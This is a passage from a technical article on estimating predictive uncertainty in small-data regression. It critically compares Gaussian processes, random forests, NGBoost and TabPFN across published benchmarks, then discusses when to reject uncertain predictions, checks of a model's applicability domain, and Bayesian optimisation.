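The within-tree part prevents some of the false certainty that arises when all trees agree, because it is positive near a cut even if every tree has the same cut. It may also count some uncertainty twice, since trees grown on different bootstrap samples already have cuts in different places and the shift moves each cut again. It adds nothing in a region where all leaves predict the same value, such as the commuter's five earliest departures, which each have a travel time of 20 minutes.

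The noise part is estimated from the training residuals, which are the differences between the training targets and the forest's predictions for them. These residuals can be much too small. In the earlier example of a fully grown forest with one input and fifty targets of pure noise, about 64% of the trees have a given case in their sample and reproduce its target exactly, so the forest's prediction for that case is close to the target. Before any smoothing, the residuals contribute only about 0.20 times the noise variance and disagreement contributes 0.53. The total is 0.73, half of the true error variance of 1.47. Smoothing and larger leaves narrow the gap because they make a prediction depend less on the case's own target.

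Out-of-bag residuals would avoid this error, and the algorithm already computes them to choose the scale. But substituting them directly could overestimate the variance, because the disagreement between deep trees already includes much of the noise. It is safer to compute the full variance for each training case from the trees that were not trained on it, then multiply all variances by the mean squared standardised error of the out-of-bag predictions. With fifty cases, that factor has a standard error of at least 20%.

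## Direct comparisons on small datasets

Direct comparisons of the two models contradict one another. On a yacht-hull drag dataset, for example, the Gaussian process performed much worse than a random forest in one study and much better in another. Most of the studies differ in how carefully each model was fitted, so their settings matter as much as their results.

### Liu and colleagues' log losses

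In the first version of their paper, from May 2025, Liu and colleagues compared models on 14 public datasets, using training sets of 10 to 500 points. They repeated every combination of dataset and training size 100 times, for a total of 9,100 experiments. For each model, they reported the median percentage improvement in log loss over a baseline, an ordinary random forest of 100 trees.

The Gaussian process had a worse log loss than the baseline on 11 of the 14 datasets. The smoothed forest had a better log loss than the baseline on 11, and an ordinary forest with 1,000 trees did on 12. If a method were equally likely to do better or worse than the baseline on each dataset, it would do better on 11 or more about 3% of the time and on 12 or more about 0.6% of the time. The same probabilities apply to doing worse, so chance is an unlikely explanation for any of these counts.

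However, the counts do not show how large the differences are. If the trees' predictions follow a normal distribution, estimating their variance from 100 trees adds about 0.005 to the expected log loss, and the simulation error in the mean adds at most another 0.005. Growing ten times as many trees removes most of this error, but the gain of about 0.01 would be too small to matter in practice, even if it were consistent across datasets. The gain can be much larger where nearly all trees agree, because extra trees help keep the variance away from zero. A better result on 12 datasets could reflect either a small, consistent gain or these larger ones.

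A more serious problem with the comparison is that the smoothed forest's variance includes an estimate of the noise, while the ordinary forest's apparently consists only of the disagreement between trees. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the noise estimate rather than from smoothing. In the earlier example of a fully grown forest trained on pure noise, adding the noise estimate raised the stated variance from 0.53 to 0.73 times the noise variance, closer to the correct value of 1.47. This lowers the expected log loss by 0.22 without changing the predicted values. The gain would be greater with larger leaves, because the trees would disagree less and the residuals would contain more of the noise.

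A fair comparison of the two forests would need the same kind of noise estimate added to both, or both recalibrated on their out-of-bag errors. The Gaussian process already has a noise term, so a missing noise estimate doesn't explain its poor result, and if anything, the baseline was at a disadvantage.

Percentage improvements in log loss also have the wrong sign when the baseline loss is negative, which is most likely for the stock data. The stock targets are so small that the largest error in a test set is typically about 0.03, and a calibrated normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01 has an expected log loss of −3.2. The count of 11 or 12 datasets could therefore be off by one or more in either direction.

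### The revised version

In May 2026, Liu and colleagues replaced this evaluation with one that uses ten datasets and training sets of 50 to 500 points. The new evaluation measures only prediction accuracy, so the log-loss results appear only in the first version of the paper. The revised paper lists variance estimation as a topic for future work.

The accuracy results are still informative, because a model with large errors cannot have a good log loss. The table shows the average percentage reduction in mean squared error compared with an ordinary forest of ten trees, with standard errors in brackets. Negative numbers mean larger errors. The two smoothed forests also have ten trees each. One uses a single smoothing scale per tree, and the other uses a separate scale for every input.

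| Dataset | Forest of 100 trees | Gaussian process | Smoothed, one scale per tree | Smoothed, one scale per tree and input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant output | 7.6 (0.2) | −76.5 (4.1) | 11.3 (0.2) | 12.4 (0.2) |
| Real estate | 6.8 (0.3) | −100.8 (1.8) | −28.4 (1.1) | 3.0 (0.4) |
| Yacht | 33.2 (1.2) | −284.6 (14.8) | −185.6 (9.8) | 26.6 (0.9) |
| Stock | 12.0 (0.3) | −422.9 (5.2) | −369.1 (4.3) | 16.2 (0.3) |
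| Red wine quality | 6.5 (0.2) | −24.7 (0.4) | −3.3 (0.4) | 7.5 (0.2) |
| Forest fires | 5.5 (0.2) | 19.0 (0.3) | 17.5 (0.2) | 15.6 (0.2) |

The Gaussian process did worse than the ten-tree forest on nine of the ten datasets, although on one of these, a fertility dataset of 100 cases, the difference was smaller than its standard error. It did clearly better on the tenth, the forest fires dataset. The smoothed forest with separate scales had a smaller error than the 100-tree forest in 64% of the 5,300 runs, and a smaller error than the Gaussian process in 88%.

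### Was the Gaussian process fitted well?

An error more than five times the baseline's, as on the stock data, suggests a bad fit rather than a small disadvantage. On the power plant data, the Gaussian process of Liu and colleagues had a mean squared error of 40.4 with 500 training points. Duan and colleagues fitted a linear model to the same dataset of 9,568 cases and got a root mean squared error of 4.42, equivalent to a mean squared error of 19.5. They had far more training data, but a linear model with four inputs needs little, and training it on 500 points should raise its mean squared error by only about 1%. A Gaussian process can easily approximate a linear function, so something must have gone wrong in the fit.

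The published description suggests several causes. These are inferences, but anyone can test them with the code and data that Liu and colleagues have released.

One possible reason for the Gaussian process's poor results is its length scale. The revised paper describes a Matérn kernel, a common alternative to the squared exponential that allows rougher functions. It refers to "the length scale" in the singular, so all inputs apparently shared one, and it mentions no rescaling of the inputs. If one input varies by hundreds and another by thousandths, a shared length scale that suits the first keeps the model from detecting the effect of the second. Results from the smoothed forests support this explanation. On the real estate, yacht and stock data, the version with one scale per tree also did badly, and using a separate scale for each input turned large losses into gains. Liu and colleagues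 used the version with separate scales in their main comparison, but apparently did not give the Gaussian process separate scales.

On some datasets, the Gaussian process seems to have predicted almost the same value for every case. A smoothed forest's predictions all approach the global average as the smoothing scale grows. On the stock data, two of the smoothed forests that Liu and colleagues tested with scales shared across all trees had exactly the same result, −413.99%, as one would expect if both had reached that constant. The Gaussian process's result was close, at −422.9%. On the forest fires data, the forests with shared scales improved on the baseline by about 18% and the Gaussian process by 19%. A constant prediction is hard to beat when the inputs contain hardly any information about the target, but it does very badly when they contain a lot.

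This would also explain why the Gaussian process fell further behind on the stock data as the training sets grew, from −216% with 50 points to −541% with 500. The forest improved with more training data, which a constant prediction does not. The cause may be the tiny scale of the targets. The paper mentions fitting the length scale and the noise variance, but not the signal variance. If the signal variance stayed at 1 while the targets varied by hundredths, the prior would favor functions that vary far more than the real one.

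Duplicate rows are a third possibility. Liu and colleagues drew their training sets with replacement, so the same case can appear several times, and exact copies favor a Gaussian process fit with almost no noise and a very short length scale. The table shows the expected number of repeated draws for the aquatic toxicity (546 molecules), yacht (308 hull tests) and power plant (9,568 hours of operation) datasets.

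| Dataset | Training draws | Expected repeats | Squared error, forest of 100 trees | Squared error, Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aquatic toxicity | 50 | 2 | 2.12 | 2.35 |
| Aquatic toxicity | 500 | 172 | 1.39 | 2.71 |
| Yacht | 50 | 4 | 25.3 | 135.5 |
| Yacht | 300 | 108 | 2.08 | 3.88 |
| Power plant | 50 | 0.1 | 32.3 | 51.7 |
| Power plant | 500 | 13 | 19.8 | 40.4 |

On the toxicity data, the Gaussian process's error rose with more training data, which should not happen to a model that is working properly. Duplicates could produce this pattern if they lead to a very short length scale, because a new molecule is then treated as unrelated to all the training molecules and the model predicts little more than the average. The yacht data also fit this explanation. The error fell steeply there despite 108 repeats, but hull tests have very little noise, so a noise estimate near zero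 is almost correct. Duplicates cannot fully explain the Gaussian process's poor results, however, because its error was still 60% larger than the forest's with a training set of 50 power plant cases, which usually contains no repeats.

If the first version fitted its Gaussian processes in the same way, its log losses are weak evidence of what a well-fitted one can achieve on these datasets.

### The NGBoost benchmark

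An older benchmark with a more flexible Gaussian process points the other way. Duan and colleagues published it in 2020 to test their own method, NGBoost, which grows trees one after another. NGBoost starts by giving every training case the same normal distribution, with the overall mean and standard deviation of the targets. In each round it fits one small tree to correct the means and another to correct the logarithms of the standard deviations, and adds a small fraction of their output to the current values. For case $i$, the two trees aim at

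$$y_i - \mu_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_i^2 - 1\right)$$

The first tree raises predictions that were too low and lowers those that were too high. The second widens the distributions where the standardised errors are larger than 1 in absolute value, and narrows them where the errors are smaller. A validation set determines when to stop.

Both targets come from the slope of the log loss, after a correction called the natural gradient. Without this correction, the first target would be divided by $\sigma_i^2$, and cases with a small standard deviation early on would dominate the learning. On the yacht data, dropping the correction raised the log loss from 0.20 to 3.29.

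The Gaussian process in this benchmark had a separate length scale for each input. Duan and colleagues standardised all inputs and targets, then chose the kernel's hyperparameters by maximising the marginal likelihood and the noise level by grid search. They also tested a distributional forest, whose trees estimate a mean and a standard deviation in each leaf, so its variance includes the noise. On the smaller datasets, they trained on 90% of the rows in each of 20 random splits.

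These are the log losses on the five smallest datasets, with the reported standard errors in brackets. The last column is calculated from the root mean squared error of an ordinary 500-tree forest in the same paper. It shows the log loss this forest would have if it used that error as the standard deviation of every prediction.

| Dataset | Rows | Gaussian process | NGBoost | Distributional forest | Ordinary forest, constant uncertainty |
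|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 308 | 0.10 (0.26) | 0.20 (0.26) | 2.94 (0.09) | 0.92 |
| Boston housing | 506 | 2.37 (0.24) | 2.43 (0.15) | 2.67 (0.08) | 2.51 |
| Energy | 768 | 0.66 (0.17) | 0.60 (0.45) | 1.53 (0.14) | 0.77 |
| Concrete | 1,030 | 3.03 (0.11) | 3.04 (0.17) | 3.38 (0.05) | 3.08 |
| Red wine | 1,588 | 0.95 (0.06) | 0.91 (0.06) | 1.05 (0.15) | 0.73 |

The Gaussian process beat the distributional forest on all five datasets and performed about as well as NGBoost. On the yacht data, it gave the observed values about 17 times the density that the forest did, a difference of 2.84 in log density.

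Here, though, the distributional forest seems to have been the badly fitted model. Its root mean squared error on the yacht data was 4.19, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary forest. The distributional forest used 200 trees with default settings, which require at least seven cases in every leaf and don't split nodes with fewer than 20 cases. Leaves of that size smooth away a lot of detail when the training set has 277 rows.

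Most of the difference disappears in the last column, where an ordinary forest is given the same standard deviation for every prediction. Its log loss would have been within 0.15 of the Gaussian process's on the Boston, energy and concrete data, and better on the wine data. The Gaussian process would keep a large lead, 0.82, only on the yacht data. This calculation slightly favors the forest because it takes the standard deviation from the test errors, but an estimate from out-of-bag errors should be close. On every dataset except Boston, the distributional forest's stated uncertainty gave a log loss no better than a constant standard deviation would have given with the same predictions.

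The distributional forest had a lower log loss than the Gaussian process on two of the larger datasets, power plant output (2.68 compared with 2.81) and protein structure (2.59 compared with 2.89). The Gaussian process used for these datasets was an approximation that summarised the data with 1,000 points, so the results are weaker evidence about the exact model.

### Optimisation and chemistry

Mlakar, Tušar and Filipic, in *Comparing Random Forest and Gaussian Process Modeling in the Gp-demo Algorithm*, compared the two models as substitutes for a slow calculation. Their algorithm searches for solutions that do well on several objectives at once, and uses a fast model to choose which candidates to evaluate exactly. They found that the Gaussian process was more accurate and had narrower confidence intervals, and concluded that it suits this purpose better.

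Narrow intervals reduce the number of evaluations needed if they are well calibrated, but interval width measures only sharpness. The Gaussian process's higher accuracy makes its narrower intervals plausible here, but does not show that they contained the right share of outcomes.

In *Calibration and generalizability of probabilistic models on low-data chemical datasets with Dionysus*, Tom, Hickman and colleagues (2022) compared the calibration of models that predicted three measured properties of small molecules: how fast they biodegrade (150 molecules), their energy of solvation in water (637) and their solubility (1,116). They trained on 70% of each dataset, used 10% to decide when to stop training, and tested on 20%. Their tree model was NGBoost, with 2,000 trees. They call it a random forest method, but each tree corrects the earlier ones, so its uncertainty does not come from disagreement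 between independent trees.

They described the molecules in several ways. A fingerprint is a list of 2,048 yes-or-no entries that record which fragments a molecule contains. For these, the Gaussian process used the Tanimoto similarity as its kernel:

$$\frac{\text{number of entries that are "yes" for both molecules}}{\text{number of entries that are "yes" for at least one}}$$

For 1,613 physical and chemical descriptors, it used the squared exponential kernel.

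The Gaussian process did best with fingerprints. With descriptors, it and the random forest were both competitive, and on the smallest dataset both beat the neural networks. The uncertainty score was the miscalibration area, which is hard to interpret on test sets this small. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have an average area of about 0.057 on the smallest test set (30 molecules) and about 0.02 on the largest (223 molecules), so smaller differences between two good models may be due to chance.

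Tom and colleagues also trained the models on a few families of similar molecules at a time and tested them on molecules from all families. With few families, NGBoost was more accurate and better calibrated than the Gaussian process. On the solubility data, the Gaussian process became more accurate once it had enough training molecules. On the smaller datasets, however, its calibration got worse as the number of families grew. Its predictive distributions were too wide, possibly because molecules from a different family had low similarity to most of the training set, which increased their predicted variance. Duplicates or a very long length scale can have the opposite effect and make the model overconfident.

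In another experiment, the models started with a random 5% of the molecules and then chose which ones to measure next. Each run counted how many of the top 10% it found. The solubility data gave these averages over 30 runs:

| Model | Fingerprints | Descriptors |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 76.7 | 87.6 |
| NGBoost | 71.8 | 88.2 |
| Random choice | 25.5 | 25.5 |

The description of the molecules mattered more than the choice between these two models. In the search with descriptors, NGBoost was generally more accurate and better calibrated than the other model, but the two found almost the same number of good molecules.

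### TabPFN, a pretrained alternative

TabPFN is a neural network for small tables that needs no fitting to the user's data. Its developers trained it in advance on synthetic tables, generated for instance from random chains of cause and effect or from random neural networks, with missing values, outliers and useless inputs added. For each table, the network received some rows with their targets and predicted the distribution of the targets in the other rows.

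TabPFN approximates Bayesian prediction with a trained network. If training uses a proper score such as the log loss, the network achieves the best average score by outputting the posterior predictive distribution, with the table-generating programs defining the prior. For a new dataset, the user supplies the training rows and the new inputs together, and the network directly computes a predictive distribution, which need not be normal or even symmetric. Unlike a Gaussian process, TabPFN does not separate noise from model uncertainty, and it has no length scales for an analyst to inspect.

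Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models*, compared TabPFN 2.5 with GP+, their own Gaussian process package. GP+ used its default settings, a squared exponential kernel with a separate length scale for each input. The training sets had 10 or 40 points per input, which meant between 40 and 1,600 points. Instead of log loss, they used the interval score of the central 95% interval from $L$ to $U$:

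$$(U - L) + \frac{2}{0.05} \times \text{distance by which the target misses the interval}$$

The score was divided by the standard deviation of the test targets. Lower scores are better, and each unit of distance outside the interval adds as much to the score as 40 units of width. A calibrated normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ has an expected score of about $4.7\,\sigma$, of which $3.9\,\sigma$ is width. The table gives medians over 20 training sets. The first four problems are test functions with very little added noise, and the last two are real datasets.

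| Problem | Inputs | Training points | Gaussian process | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Griewank | 10 | 100 | 0.11 | 2.46 |
| Ackley | 10 | 100 | 1.57 | 1.89 |
| Rosenbrock | 10 | 100 | 2.21 | 2.08 |
| Rosenbrock | 10 | 400 | 1.59 | 0.50 |
| Buckling | 4 | 40 | 1.57 | 0.66 |
| Buckling | 4 | 160 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Elevators | 18 | 180 | 2.06 | 1.59 |
| Pumadyn | 32 | 320 | 0.97 | 1.20 |

With ten points per input, the Gaussian process scored better in 17 of 28 combinations of test function, number of inputs and noise level. With forty points per input, TabPFN scored better in most combinations. It caught up on the Ackley function and did far better on Rosenbrock and the similar Dixon–Price function, where the Gaussian process barely improved with more data.

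The kernel caused that. Johnson and colleagues replaced the squared distance in the exponent with the distance raised to a power that can be set using the marginal likelihood, and the Gaussian process did much better on both functions. The Gaussian process also came closer to the limit set by the noise in low-noise problems. On a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing, with 400 points and little noise, it scored 0.033 and TabPFN scored 0.082.

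On the buckling problem, which includes categorical inputs, a Gaussian process with 40 points predicted more accurately than TabPFN (root mean squared error of 0.17 versus 0.42), but its 95% intervals were too narrow, with an average width of only 0.044. If the errors were about the same size everywhere, calibrated intervals would have been about 15 times as wide. Almost all of the Gaussian process's score came from targets outside the intervals. This failure had largely disappeared with 160 points.

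*TabPFN* (2025) reports a clearer advantage for the pretrained model on five real datasets, with 1,000 training rows, 250 test rows and 20 random splits. TabPFN had the lower CRPS on all five and narrower 95% intervals on four, and its coverage was close to the stated level throughout. The Gaussian process's kernel and noise standard deviation were selected by marginal likelihood, the kernel from three families and the noise from four values between 0.05 and 0.2.

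That upper limit may have worsened the Gaussian process's results. For a normal distribution, TabPFN's average interval width of 1.51 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.39, and its average CRPS of 0.212 corresponds to about 0.38. If these numbers are in the same units as the noise grid, and if most of this uncertainty is noise, the true noise was nearly twice the largest value in the grid. The Gaussian process would then have fitted the rest of the scatter as real variation in the function.

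Neither TabPFN study included a random forest, so they do not show how a forest with corrected uncertainties would compare with TabPFN.

### Why the results conflict

The studies differ in almost every choice that earlier sections found to matter:

| Study | Training cases | Gaussian process kernel | Variance of the tree model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | 10–500 | probably as in 2026 | disagreement between trees; noise added only to the smoothed forest | log loss, median percentage improvement |
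| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | 50–500 | Matérn, apparently one length scale | none | squared error |
| Duan and colleagues, five smallest datasets | 277–1,429 | one length scale per input | estimated in the leaves, or by boosting | log loss |
| Tom and colleagues | 105–781 | Tanimoto or squared exponential | estimated by boosting | miscalibration area |
| Johnson and colleagues | 40–1,600 | squared exponential, one length scale per input | no tree model | interval score |
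| *TabPFN* | 1,000 | best of three families | no tree model | CRPS and coverage |

Liu's and Duan's experiments share three datasets, which helps separate the effect of the data from the effect of the fitting. On red wine and power plant output, the two studies agree once the ordinary forest replaces the distributional one. The forest was more accurate than the Gaussian process in Liu's experiments. In Duan's, it would have had a lower log loss than the Gaussian process even with a constant standard deviation (0.73 versus 0.95 for wine, and 2.60 versus 2.81 for the power plant).

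The real conflict is over the yacht data. Liu and colleagues found that the Gaussian process had nearly twice the squared error of a 100-tree forest with 300 training draws, and more than five times as much with 50. In the benchmark by Duan and colleagues, the Gaussian process had a log loss of 0.10. If it was calibrated, its typical error was about 0.27, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary forest. Duan's training sets had 277 different hull tests and Liu's largest had about 192, counting repeats once, but that difference is too small to explain the reversal. The length scales are a likelier cause, since giving each input its own smoothing scale made a large difference to Liu's forests on the same data.

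The type of data probably matters as well. The Gaussian process did best on yacht drag, wing weight and the Griewank function, all of which have very little noise and vary smoothly with the inputs. On wine quality, which tasters judged, it did worse than an ordinary forest. Smoothness alone is not enough. The Rosenbrock function is a simple polynomial, but the Gaussian process learned it well from 400 points only with a different kernel.

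The choice of score can change which model ranks higher. A Gaussian process that predicts the average for every case can do well on miscalibration area but badly on log loss. A forest whose variance is occasionally near zero can have a good median log loss but a very poor mean. Foldager and colleagues found almost equal calibration errors for the two models on artificial functions, but they were measuring something different from Liu and colleagues, so both results could be right even if every model had been fitted well.

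## Using uncertainty to decide when not to trust a prediction

An engineer with predictions for forty candidate designs does not have to rely on all forty, because some designs can go to a physical test or a full simulation instead. The case for letting the model's stated uncertainty pick them has three premises:

1. Some predictions have a much larger expected error than others.
2. The model states a larger uncertainty for those predictions.
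3. The user has an alternative, such as a measurement, that costs less than relying on them.

If all three hold, the user should withhold the most uncertain predictions or measure instead.

### Do the premises hold?

If the noise and our knowledge of the function are the same everywhere, expected errors do not differ, and withholding predictions does not change the typical error. If a fifth of the cases have errors twice as large as the rest, leaving out exactly that fifth lowers the root mean squared error by 21%. If their errors are three times as large, it falls by 38%. In the largest solubility forest of Rasmussen and colleagues, typical errors in the most uncertain bin were nearly twice those in the least uncertain bin, so the possible gain was modest.

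Evidence is mixed on whether stated uncertainty is larger where errors are larger. For the Gaussian processes that Capone and colleagues rescaled, the posterior variance gave intervals about as wide as a constant would have given, so it was little help in locating the errors. But that test used random splits, in which the test cases resemble the training cases. Model uncertainty varies more when some inputs are unusual, and users are more likely to need a warning about predictions for those inputs.

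Withholding a prediction is useful only if the alternative reduces the error that matters. Testing a design reveals its actual performance, apart from measurement noise. A commuter can't measure tomorrow's journey in advance, and recording more journeys reduces model uncertainty but not the random variation between journeys. If the journey time for a 7:30 departure is uncertain because of traffic lights, withholding the prediction achieves nothing, and it makes more sense to leave earlier.

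### Refusing a fixed share or setting a tolerance

Denis, Hebiri and Zaoui (2020), in *Regression with reject option and application to kNN*, work out when a model should refuse to predict. They set a price $\lambda$ for each refusal, in units of squared error. Using the prediction $\mu(x)$ costs on average

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y - \mu(x))^2 \mid x\right] = \tau^2(x) + \left(f(x) - \mu(x)\right)^2$$

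where $\tau^2(x)$ is the noise variance at $x$ and $f$ is the true function. Refusing costs $\lambda$, so the best rule uses the prediction only if the sum is at most $\lambda$. Denis and colleagues prove that the best possible predictor knows $f$, which makes the last term zero and leaves a limit on the noise variance alone. With fifty training points the last term matters, so the user should compare $\lambda$ with the whole predictive variance, including model uncertainty.

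Suppose a measurement costs 1 and the true standard deviation of the prediction error is 2. The expected squared error is 4, so measuring is the better choice. If the model's predicted standard deviation is 0.5, the user expects a squared error of 0.25 and accepts the prediction, for an expected loss of 4 instead of 1. If the two standard deviations are swapped, the user pays 1 for a measurement to avoid an expected loss of 0.25. Underconfidence therefore wastes at most the cost of the measurement in each case, while the loss from overconfidence has no upper limit.

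Mistakes near the tolerance do little harm, because a wrong decision adds only the difference between the expected squared error and $\lambda$ to the expected loss. If all standard deviations are 20% too small, the user accepts cases with a true variance of up to $1/0.8^2 = 1.56$ times $\lambda$, and each wrongly accepted case adds at most $0.56\lambda$. A rough recalibration with twenty held-out cases may therefore be enough, provided that the remaining errors are similar for all inputs.

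Calibration on average is not enough to decide which predictions to refuse. In the earlier traffic example, the model gives every journey a standard deviation of 4 minutes, but the true value is 2 minutes before 7:20 and 5.3 minutes afterwards. If each refusal incurs a loss of 10, the user refuses every prediction, because the predicted variance of 16 is higher. Accepting the early predictions, whose true variance is 4, and refusing the late ones would reduce the average loss to 7.

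A user who can test a fifth of the designs can refuse the predictions for the most uncertain fifth and test those designs instead. This requires only a good ranking of the designs by uncertainty, since multiplying every standard deviation by ten would select the same ones. Denis and colleagues set the cut-off using inputs without targets, which are usually easy to get. With 100 such inputs, the share of new cases refused would typically be within about 4 percentage points of the intended 20%. The method needs a way to break ties, because a model may give many cases the same uncertainty.

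Estimating the variance is the difficult part. Regression has no clear equivalent of a classifier's confidence score unless the model outputs probabilities (*Rejection via Learning Density Ratios*, 2024). Denis and colleagues fit a second regression model to the squared errors of the first. *Variance function estimation in regression model via aggregation procedures* (2021) uses this approach to build refusal rules from random forests and other models. *Selective Nonparametric Regression via Testing* (2023) tests the variance statistically instead of treating the estimate as exact, which seems sensible for small datasets, where the estimate may be far off.

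### Error against the share of predictions kept

An analyst can test whether refusing uncertain predictions works by removing test cases one step at a time, from the highest stated uncertainty to the lowest, and plotting the error of the rest against the share kept. The table shows the results for the five journeys from the calibration section, which had standard deviations rising from 2 to 6 minutes and errors of 1, 4, 2, 3 and 9 minutes, in the same order. The last column shows the results of removing the largest actual errors first, which nobody could do in practice.

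| Journeys kept | Root mean squared error, by stated uncertainty | Root mean squared error, by actual error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Removing cases at random would leave the mean squared error unchanged on average. If the ranking is useful, the error falls as the share of cases kept shrinks. With few cases, it can still rise at some steps, as it does here when the number of journeys kept drops from three to two.

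The last column is too strict a standard. If all errors are normal with the same standard deviation, removing the largest fifth lowers the mean squared error by 56%, but a correct uncertainty estimate would be the same for every case and so could not identify which ones to remove. A fairer reference is the curve for artificial errors drawn from the model's own predictive distributions, the method Rasmussen and colleagues used for the rank correlation.

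Small test sets are a problem here too. With twenty test cases, a fifth is only four. If the errors are normal and the stated uncertainties carry no information, the mean squared error of those four will still exceed three times that of the other sixteen about 5% of the time. With 100 test cases, the ratio exceeded 5% of the time is about 1.7.

### Three hard cases

Random test splits say little about the situations in which a warning matters most. Suppose the commuter has recorded journeys between 7:00 and 8:00, with a gap between 7:20 and 7:40. Three things could go wrong with a new prediction:

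| Case | Gaussian process | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| The commuter leaves at 3:00 in the morning | Higher uncertainty, unless the length scale is too long | No further increase beyond the outermost training point |
| A level crossing closes from 7:25 to 7:35 | Higher uncertainty if the gap is wide compared with the length scale | Higher uncertainty only if targets on the two sides differ |
| New roadworks lengthen the usual 7:45 journey | No signal | No signal |

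#### An input far from the data

The Gaussian process has a clear advantage outside the training range, because its variance rises towards the prior value with distance from the data, while the forest's variance stays constant. Both behaviours appeared on the two-point dataset. Kim and Choi list the constant variance as a limitation of all the tree-based models they tested, including their own, and write that uncertainty should grow outside the training range even if the prediction is wrong. Their preliminary experiments suggest that adding noise to the duplicated training points may help.

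The advantage disappears if the fitted length scale is very long, because the Gaussian process then gives no more warning than the forest does.

#### An unseen jump in a gap

Neither model can detect the crossing. A Gaussian process's uncertainty reflects only how far away the nearest data are. Suppose the function is 1 at two training points one length scale apart, and the signal variance is 1. The posterior standard deviation halfway between them is 0.17, so if the true value there is 3, the prediction is off by eleven standard deviations. If the points are four length scales apart, the standard deviation is 0.98 and the prediction is off by less than three standard deviations.

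The trees in a forest all predict 1 throughout the gap, however wide it is. The forest does better when the targets on the two sides differ, because its trees then disagree about where the change occurs. For the step from 0 to 1 at input 0.9, the true value at 0.8 was almost eight standard deviations from the Gaussian process's prediction but only 1.7 from the forest's. The forest's uncertainty is a useful warning there because its assumptions suit a step.

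#### A changed relation at familiar inputs

Both models compute their uncertainty from the training data and the new input, and the roadworks change neither. A 7:45 departure therefore gets the same prediction and uncertainty as before. Any other method that uses only inputs would also miss the change, because detecting it requires new targets.

A few errors may be enough to detect the change. Suppose the stated standard deviation is 4 minutes and the roadworks add 8 minutes, so that the standardised errors average 2 instead of 0. A single value of 2 is weak evidence, since a calibrated model produces one at least that large, in either direction, about 5% of the time. But the average of four independent errors has a standard error of 0.5, so an average of 2 is four standard errors from zero. This check needs calibrated uncertainties, because an overconfident model produces large standardised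 errors even without roadworks.

Recording roadworks as an additional input could place a journey with roadworks outside the range of the training data. If every training journey had the value "no", a Gaussian process with a suitable length scale for that input would be less certain when the value is "yes". A forest's prediction and uncertainty would stay the same, because no tree can split on an input that never varied in training.

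### Checking whether an input is in the model's domain

A random forest doesn't flag inputs far from its training data, so users often add a separate check. Chemists call the region in which a model is reliable its applicability domain. *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026), a software library for molecular data, includes eleven ways to test whether an input lies inside it. The simplest is a bounding box, which accepts any case whose inputs all lie within their training ranges. If the commuter recorded early journeys only on dry days and late ones only in the rain, the box still accepts an early journey in the rain, although the data contain no such journey. A convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all training points, can exclude such combinations. Other checks measure the distance to the nearest training points. Leverage measures how unusual an input is for a linear model,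 and is proportional to the variance of that model's fitted value.

All of these checks need a threshold, and distance alone does not determine where predictions go wrong. *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) uses a method by Schultz and colleagues to choose the threshold. The method estimates how densely the training data cover the neighbourhood of an input, converts this density into a distance, and relates the distance to the size of the prediction errors and to the miscalibration area. The threshold is the distance that best separates reliable from unreliable predictions, judged by the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms. Materials beyond the threshold get a lower priority for computationally demanding follow-up calculations. This seems a better way to define a domain than a fixed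 distance, because it is based on the failures the user cares about.

A large test of domain detection had discouraging results. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) tested fifteen detectors on neural networks that predict properties of materials. They trained each network without one group of materials, such as nitrides or cubic crystals. They then checked whether a detector could use the network's internal representation of each material to distinguish that group from the kinds of materials the network was trained on. Across four network designs, five properties and fifteen groupings, 264 combinations had enough data.

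The measure was the probability that a detector scores a random unfamiliar material higher than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best detector, based on similarity to the nearest training material, averaged 0.531. Even classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged about 0.54, although they did very well in a few combinations. In many of the others, the representation apparently no longer contained the information a detector needs.

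However, unfamiliar materials are not always hard to predict. In 111 of the 264 combinations, the network's average error on the excluded group was no larger than on familiar materials, so a warning would have been little use. In the other combinations, detectors based on distance or density worked better when the error rose more. Yu and colleagues also removed the materials with the highest scores and measured the error on the rest. The detectors averaged between 0.14 and 0.37 on a scale where 0 is random removal and 1 is removing the materials with the largest errors first.

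These results do not apply directly to a Gaussian process or forest with five measured inputs, because distances between measured inputs keep information that a neural network may discard. But the results do show that a domain check, like a variance, needs to be tested against actual errors.

### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation uses uncertainty in the opposite way. Instead of avoiding uncertain predictions, it may choose them on purpose, because an experiment there could reveal something better than the best result so far. The procedure repeats four steps:

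1. Fit a model to all results so far.
2. Score every candidate with an acquisition function, which combines the predicted mean and standard deviation.
3. Run the experiment with the best score.
4. Add the result to the data.

A common acquisition function is the expected improvement. If lower values are better and $y_{\min}$ is the lowest so far, it is

$$(y_{\min} - \mu)\,\Phi(u) + \sigma\,\varphi(u), \qquad u = \frac{y_{\min} - \mu}{\sigma}$$

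Suppose the fastest route so far takes 30 minutes. One new route has a predicted time of 29 minutes with a standard deviation of 1, and a second has 32 minutes with a standard deviation of 5. Their expected improvements are 1.08 and 1.15 minutes, so the algorithm tries the second route, even though its predicted time is longer. If both standard deviations were half as large, the expected improvements would be 1.00 and 0.30 minutes, and the algorithm would try the first route instead.

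An alternative is the lower confidence bound, $\mu - \kappa\sigma$, where the user chooses $\kappa$. Researchers usually measure success by regret, the gap between the best value found and the true optimum. Total regret is the sum of this gap over all steps, so finding good values sooner also lowers it.

#### Forests and Gaussian processes as guides

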